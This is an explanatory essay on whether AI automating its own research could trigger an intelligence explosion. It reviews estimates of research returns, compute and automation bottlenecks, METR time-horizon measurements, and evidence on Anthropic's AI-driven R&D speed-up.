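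Chollet had set out a mathematical version of his argument in a blog post, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time and make the best discoveries they can with the same fixed amount of effort. In his simulation, the first researcher contributed 801 points of importance on average, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that research gets exponentially harder, so exponentially growing effort yields only linear progress.

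Chollet's numbers don't support that conclusion. If importance fell by the same factor each time, the third researcher would have contributed about 120 points, not 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which rise roughly with the square root of total effort. This corresponds to an r of about a half. Exponentially growing effort would then give exponential progress at half the rate, at least until the field began to run out of discoveries. Until then, an AI that did its own research would make linear progress, whereas Chollet predicted that it would stall. Neither his prediction nor this one involves an explosion, but both depend on made-up discoveries. Chollet says he lacked data, and in the later interview he calls his view an intuition.

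Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science is simply running out of easy discoveries. Better tools and new fields keep supplying more, and experts have often declared a subject nearly complete just before a revolution in it, as physicists did in the 1890s. They put more weight on the volume of papers. Scientists can read only so many, so in a crowded field they concentrate on already famous work, and new ideas have trouble getting noticed. Universities also reward frequent publication, which discourages risky projects.

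In the idea production function, crowding of this kind lowers λ, the exponent on research labour, so extra researchers add less. If crowding is the main cause of the slowdown, better institutions could reverse some of it, and the historical record would be a poor guide to research by AI systems that can read everything in their field. If the discoveries themselves are getting harder to make, those systems will face the same problem.

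### Whether papers have become less disruptive

The best-known evidence of a slowdown comes from Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who in 2023 analysed about 45 million papers and 4 million patents. They scored each paper from −1 to 1, the most disruptive, by checking whether later papers that cited it also cited the work it built on. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing that earlier work, because it may have replaced what came before. When they cite both, the paper probably added to an existing line of research. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant.

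In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that missing data explain much of the fall. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing that paper's sources, so the paper automatically gets the top score of 1. Such gaps are more common in older records. Suppose papers with complete records always average 0.02. If 10% of early papers lack references, the early average is about 0.12. If only 1% of later papers do, the later average is about 0.03, a fall of about 75% without any change in science.

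Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains after excluding those papers. But changes in citation habits also affect the measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it doesn't rate AlphaFold as disruptive. The original 90% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much science has slowed, even if some decline is real. A fall in the average also wouldn't mean fewer breakthroughs, since their number stayed about the same while ordinary papers multiplied.

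### What AI has done for scientists so far

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier.

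The benefits to science as a whole were less clear. Hao and colleagues measured breadth by mapping papers, with similar topics close together, and comparing how much of the map equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.6% less ground. They clustered in areas with plenty of data, and the scientists who built on them engaged with one another 22% less.

Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new methods, so AI may not have caused all of the personal advantage, though the advantage persisted in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so a difference of a few per cent between them and other papers can't have narrowed science much. Most of the AI papers used older techniques, such as image-recognition networks, and the evidence on language models is preliminary. The study is therefore a better guide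 to AI as a tool for analysing data than to AI systems that plan and carry out research.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* offers one explanation for the clustering. Most AI systems learn to predict data that people have already organised around existing ideas. In the 19th century, William Farr recorded London's cholera deaths on the theory that bad air caused the disease. An AI trained on his records might have predicted which districts were in danger, but the records left out the cause, which was contaminated water. The essay gives no measurements of how much this limits current systems.

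Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to widen the gap between papers and progress, because it makes papers easier to produce and mistakes easier to make. They report that misuse of machine learning had caused errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI. They also acknowledge that AI could help find such errors.

### When more researchers can outrun harder problems

Progress can accelerate even while research productivity falls. The growth rate is research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, so it rises whenever the number of researchers grows faster than productivity falls. If chip research effort had grown 14% a year instead of 7%, transistor growth would have climbed from 35% towards 70% a year, a doubling every year. The growth rate would then have levelled off, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas faster. For growth to keep accelerating,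 the number of researchers has to grow at an ever-higher rate.

A human workforce can't do that for long. US research effort grew 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, largely because research took a rising share of the economy, and that share can't rise forever. If effort eventually grew only 1% a year, about as fast as world population does now, an r of 0.3 would give productivity growth of 0.3% a year. The evidence from the whole economy suggests that productivity growth will slow unless there is some new source of researchers.

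AI systems could be that source, since developers can copy them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies an r above 1. Chips also had an r above 1, improving about five times as fast as their research effort grew, but their progress did not accelerate because people remained the researchers.

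Whether growth accelerates also depends on how strongly better technology increases research effort. Each doubling of the technology must bring more than 1/r doublings of effort. For chips, that threshold was about a fifth of a doubling, and the industry's spending rose by about that much with each doubling of the technology. For AI software, with r between 1.2 and 1.9, the threshold is between about 0.5 and 0.8 of a doubling. AI systems could therefore become very useful research tools, as design software did for chip engineers, and still add too little to total research effort for progress to accelerate.

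## Models of AI speeding up AI research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine would design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because improvements may get harder to find and each round could then take longer than the last, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop would exist, but not how strong it would be. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates only when the returns to research, r, are above 1. Much of the recent work on Good's idea is an attempt to estimate r for AI software or to identify what such estimates leave out.

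Observers disagree about whether the feedback loop has started. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, some see its early stages in researchers' use of AI tools, while others compare those tools to modern programming languages, which replaced machine code without causing explosive progress. Both could be right, since programming languages also helped people write better software tools. The two sides differ over how much of the work AI tools do.

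### Estimating the returns to AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the condition on r with a toy model in their 2025 report for Forethought. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI programs need half as much computing, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency then triples, to six and then 18, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the number rises by only half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

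Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers doubles each time while the work needed increases by a smaller factor.

Eth and Davidson can estimate r before AI does all the research because people have been doing the same work. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Their best data come from image recognition, where the computing needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI's analysis of this field gives a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also collect estimates for other kinds of software:

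| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees.

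Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these data miss. Developers also improve AI systems after the main training, and better software can give a system new abilities as well as reducing the computing power needed for existing ones. Each of these might double r, so they estimate that r is between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, which would not be the case if hardware were fixed. Adjusting for this lowers the range to 0.5 to 2.

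These adjustments are matters of judgement, and any one of them could move an estimate of 1.4 below the threshold of 1 or well above it. Most of the data also measure the compute needed to train an AI system, while the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Two futures from the same start

Suppose AI systems take over all software research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. If doubling the researchers doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 19% longer when r is 0.8 and about 11% shorter when r is 1.2.

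| Months after automation | Efficiency if r = 0.8 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 21 | 64 | 590 |
| 12 | 114 | 4,096 | – |

With r at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity shortly after nine months. The two futures differ by only about 20% after two months, which noisy measurements could easily hide, but they differ by a factor of 28 by six months.

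Even in the fizzle case, with r = 0.8, software becomes more than a hundred times as efficient in a year, although each doubling takes longer than the last. Much of this gain comes from assuming that the first doubling takes a month. If it took six months, the same r would give only a 3.6-fold gain in the first year.

Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that a sudden abundance of automated researchers might cut this to one or two months. Chan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours.

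That estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current ones. The first such systems might need far more computing for each task, which would make the initial jump smaller. But the jump doesn't require r to be above 1. Automating research could make progress much faster for a while even if the feedback loop then died out.

### A tenfold speed-up in about 18 months

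Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't independent of their earlier report.

The paper takes its estimates of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

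Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, an increase of about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, all 8.5 take about 17 months. After that, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

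The calculation is correct, but the λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way. One possible reason is that computing power was growing at the same time and the estimate of λ includes some of its effect. With λ at 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if r stays the same, about three years if r is 1.2, and 14 or 15 months if r is 1.9.

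Progress could also be faster than the paper's figure. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of automated researchers.

In every version, r has to stay high for long enough. In the paper's version, 8.5 doublings would make software about 360 times as good on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have mostly tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may not hold when the research workforce becomes enormous.

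### A chain of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do part of the work. They do not assume full automation, which is still hypothetical.

They describe the loop as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

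(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, r, at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computing for experiments have also grown about threefold a year.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. There are almost no data on how capability affects research effort, so they calculate the required effect. Each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%, which compounds over 4.5 points to roughly the doubling of effort that the loop requires when r is 1.

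They then estimate the actual effect. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

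The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. Research also needs computing power, so making the staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple total research effort. Both points support the conclusion that the loop is still too weak.

But the threshold depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Keeping their other assumptions, these estimates give very different thresholds:

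| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% per point would already be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these figures imply. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest gains may be worth more than 9% per point. The judgement that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself is reasonable but could easily be wrong.

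Cunningham and colleagues also describe loops that run through the economy and add to the software loop. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data to make AI more capable. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6, spending on training and data adds 0.3, and spending on experiments and automated researchers adds 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even though no single loop would be enough.

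*Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The two hardware loops are slower because factories and data centres take years to build. They also depend on investors for now, since AI companies fund most of their spending with outside money rather than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues leave the hardware loops out of their estimate, so it applies only to acceleration from software.

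### How long each cycle takes

Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. The generation time limits how far growth can accelerate, as it did in Solomonoff's toy model.

Suppose each generation of AI is 50% more capable than the last. The first takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. The times for infinitely many generations add up to only 40 months, so in this model capability becomes infinite at month 40. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. The eighth generation is the first to reach this limit, and only ten generations are complete by month 40, so capability has risen about 58-fold. After that, it grows by 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year.

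Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow a similar course. Progress would accelerate while AI systems replaced slower human work, settle into faster exponential growth, then level off as it approached some limit.

Generation time, or how long it takes to develop a successor, ranges from seconds to decades. Replacing the most advanced machines for printing chips with a new generation takes decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the program around the model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks) in seconds. But Ord doubts that such quick improvement loops could produce much progress on their own, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

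Training time could limit even the tenfold speed-up. At that pace, software would double in quality about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, each model would need to be about 100 times as good as the last to maintain that pace.

Forethought replies that training can become faster. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train its next model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing. Developers can also keep improving an existing model between long training runs. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. However, efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable, so some of the slowdown would remain.

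### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers mainly learn what works by training and testing models. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold but the number of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers may have no chips to run their experiments on.

How much this matters depends on whether better software reduces the computing that experiments need. Suppose a company has enough computing for 100 test runs, each using 1% of the computing that goes into its largest model. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same tests need half the computing, so the company can run 200. But its largest model is now more advanced. If a test must use 1% of the computing that goes into that new model to show what will improve it, the company can still run only 100.

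The condition for acceleration depends heavily on whether better software also makes experiments cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If companies divide their spending efficiently, a 1% increase in research labour then adds about a third of a per cent to total research effort. If better software also makes experiments cheaper, both inputs grow together and r still has to exceed 1. If it doesn't, each doubling of software quality brings only a third of a doubling in research effort, so r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates for AI research.

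That example assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If it can't, extra researchers add even less. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to measure how well labour can do this, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether it does.

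Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the bottleneck. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing, so small experiments can be informative. Automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more useful experiments and stop them once the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as building better scaffolds.

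But small experiments may miss the most valuable improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which the available computing power limits the gains from better algorithms. In that case, if computing power stopped growing, AI would soon stop improving, however many researchers worked on it.

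They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the field expected more computing power every year. If computing power were fixed, researchers would look for a different kind of algorithm, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

A company could help settle the question by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

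### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI systems learn to do nine days' worth of the work instantly. The remaining work still takes a day, so the project becomes ten times as fast. No amount of further progress on the automated tasks can make it any faster. In general,

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of the work automated)

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Maximum speed-up |
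|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The actual speed-up will usually be smaller than the maximum. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, instead of instantly, the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast. The speed-up also depends on people spending all their time on the tasks that AI can't do.

The limit applies only while the unautomated share stays the same. Going from 90% to 95% automation doubles the maximum speedup, so the last few tasks matter far more than their share of the work suggests. Research can keep accelerating only if automation keeps spreading to the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite these bottlenecks. But they have no data on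 which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Even if progress could never speed up more than tenfold, a decade's worth could still happen in a year. That would count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

A similar limit applies to the algorithms themselves. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. Some parts have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and progress then slows until AI can improve another.

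Chan and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. AI could therefore become much better at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms without improving as quickly elsewhere. They give biology as an example of a field where AI may have to learn from slow and costly experiments. An explosion in AI research might take much longer to affect such fields.

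### Whether returns will fall

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find, as they have in fields from chips to medicine.

The usual reply is that r already accounts for research getting harder. In chips, for example, research productivity fell sharply even though r was about 5, so evidence that AI research is getting harder doesn't by itself show that r is below 1.

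Thorstad's objection is stronger if r is going to fall. Suppose r is 1.5 when AI takes over the research and drops by 0.1 with each doubling of software quality, with λ at 1. After five doublings, r is down to 1 and acceleration stops. Software is then 32 times as good, but progress is only about 2.2 times as fast as at the start, even though r began well above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues mention one reason to expect a fall, which is that AI agents that optimise algorithms may make the easy improvements quickly and then run out of them. They say researchers have often observed this pattern informally.

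Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually reach zero, since there is a limit to what software can do on fixed hardware, but they argue that the limit is probably far away. Human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible. The first AI systems able to automate research will also probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These points support the view that large improvements are possible, but they don't show how much research those improvements would take.

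The image-recognition data are more direct evidence on whether r falls rapidly. Efficiency doubled about 13 times between 2012 and 2022, more than the 8.5 doublings that Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up requires, and r averaged about 1.4. That counts against a rapid fall, but computing power grew throughout the period, which may have kept making new improvements possible.

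## Measurements of AI progress up to late 2026

Models of self-improving AI do not settle whether the feedback loop would accelerate progress or fade, so the evidence has to come from measurements of AI progress. Measurements up to late 2026 show that progress clearly sped up in 2024, when AI systems still did very little research. They also show signs of a second acceleration at one company, Anthropic, from late 2025, by which time its staff were using AI for much of their work. Researchers disagree about how much of the second acceleration AI caused.

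### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to early results on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were Epoch's Capabilities Index, a mathematics index, METR's time horizon (explained below), and an index based on WeirdML, a programming test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools.

Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about the same number of points to the Capabilities Index, so a straight-line rise in the score over time corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency, and a steeper line corresponds to faster exponential growth. In the table, y is the score, t is time, and "pace" is points gained per year. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

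| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two straight lines | Separate a and b for reasoning models and the rest | One change of pace, perhaps with a jump |
| A line with at most one bend | The data choose the date | One change of pace or none |
| Logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
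| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score reaches infinity at t₀ |

For the Capabilities Index, Epoch fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the results of the next six months. It then added one more result and repeated the process. This helps identify curves that fit past data closely but forecast badly, as very flexible curves can.

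Two straight lines gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

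The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Developers have concentrated on these subjects for that reason, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch's test is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show which curve is right. Two straight lines imply that the speed-up is over and progress will continue at the new pace, while a hyperbola implies that most of the acceleration is still to come.

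A separate Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration in the Capabilities Index to April 2024. After that, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

The index hasn't clearly sped up again. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that it had risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That rate is 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and different versions of the index.

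### What caused the bend in 2024

AI research labour probably didn't cause the 2024 bend, because AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) weren't yet good enough to help much. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this point in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, and adds that the bend appeared only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but OpenAI overtook its rivals, so its trend became the frontier's.

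This pattern fits the introduction of reasoning models better than it fits a cause common to all developers, such as cheaper chips. But Epoch notes that, with these models, developers began using both far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and far more computing power per answer within a few months. Its data can't separate the effects of these changes.

More computing power was therefore probably part of the explanation, but mainly because developers found new uses for it. Training compute had already been growing about fourfold a year. If each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of index points, steady growth makes the index rise in a straight line. For training compute alone to make the index rise faster, its growth would have had to speed up.

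Revenue growth is harder to rule out as a cause of the faster progress, since revenue pays for chips and staff. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. However, most of this rise came after the bend, and better models bring in more revenue, so faster progress probably caused some of it.

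Growth in total revenue can also speed up without any company growing faster. According to Todd, OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. Hanson's sums of exponentials accelerate in the same way.

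### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same ones. In its method, a model's chance of success falls with the time t that a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

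GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. The pace depends on the starting date, as the figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) show:

| Models released since | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
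| 2024 | 89 days |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or about a month's growth at the fastest rate. In later estimates, the doubling time was about four months. Growth in horizons therefore seems to have sped up at about the same time as growth in the Capabilities Index, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both measures depend heavily on programming.

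METR warned in May that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models solve most of the longest tasks. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take 16 hours and b is 1. A model that solves eight of them has an estimated horizon of 64 hours, and one that solves nine has a horizon of 144 hours. Solving one more task more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are far longer than any task the model attempted.

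The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averaged only successful human attempts and estimated the time for tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

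Doublings of an AI system's time horizon also don't all represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

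Leading models passed through the easy range between about 2023 and early 2025. If Fithian is right, horizons grew quickly in those years partly because the tasks were barely getting harder. Keeping the same doubling time after that would have required faster improvement, so the chart may understate how much improvement in underlying ability has sped up since.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs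 useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Anthropic's speed-up

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

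Anthropic used a factor of two as its early warning threshold for dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

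Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details might give others "a road map" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

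Part of the rise may have been a one-off jump at Mythos, which scored much higher than Anthropic's earlier models. Such a jump makes any line drawn through it steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. The lasting speed-up would then be smaller than METR's central figure, though still within its range.

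In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that the unreleased models rule out a jump with no lasting change of pace, which could be argued for from the released models alone. Including the newest of these unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI

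METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index measures work that is easy to check and because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

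Anthropic's staff give much larger figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

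Computing power for experiments is one reason the two differ. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With computing fixed, multiplying labour by 12 would make progress about four times as fast, and doubling the pace would require about 3.5 times the labour. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a large gain in individual productivity, but not one as large as staff members report.

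Tadepalli's main argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. When he counts the extra chips, he finds that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles its research computing, the pace of research doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by 46%.

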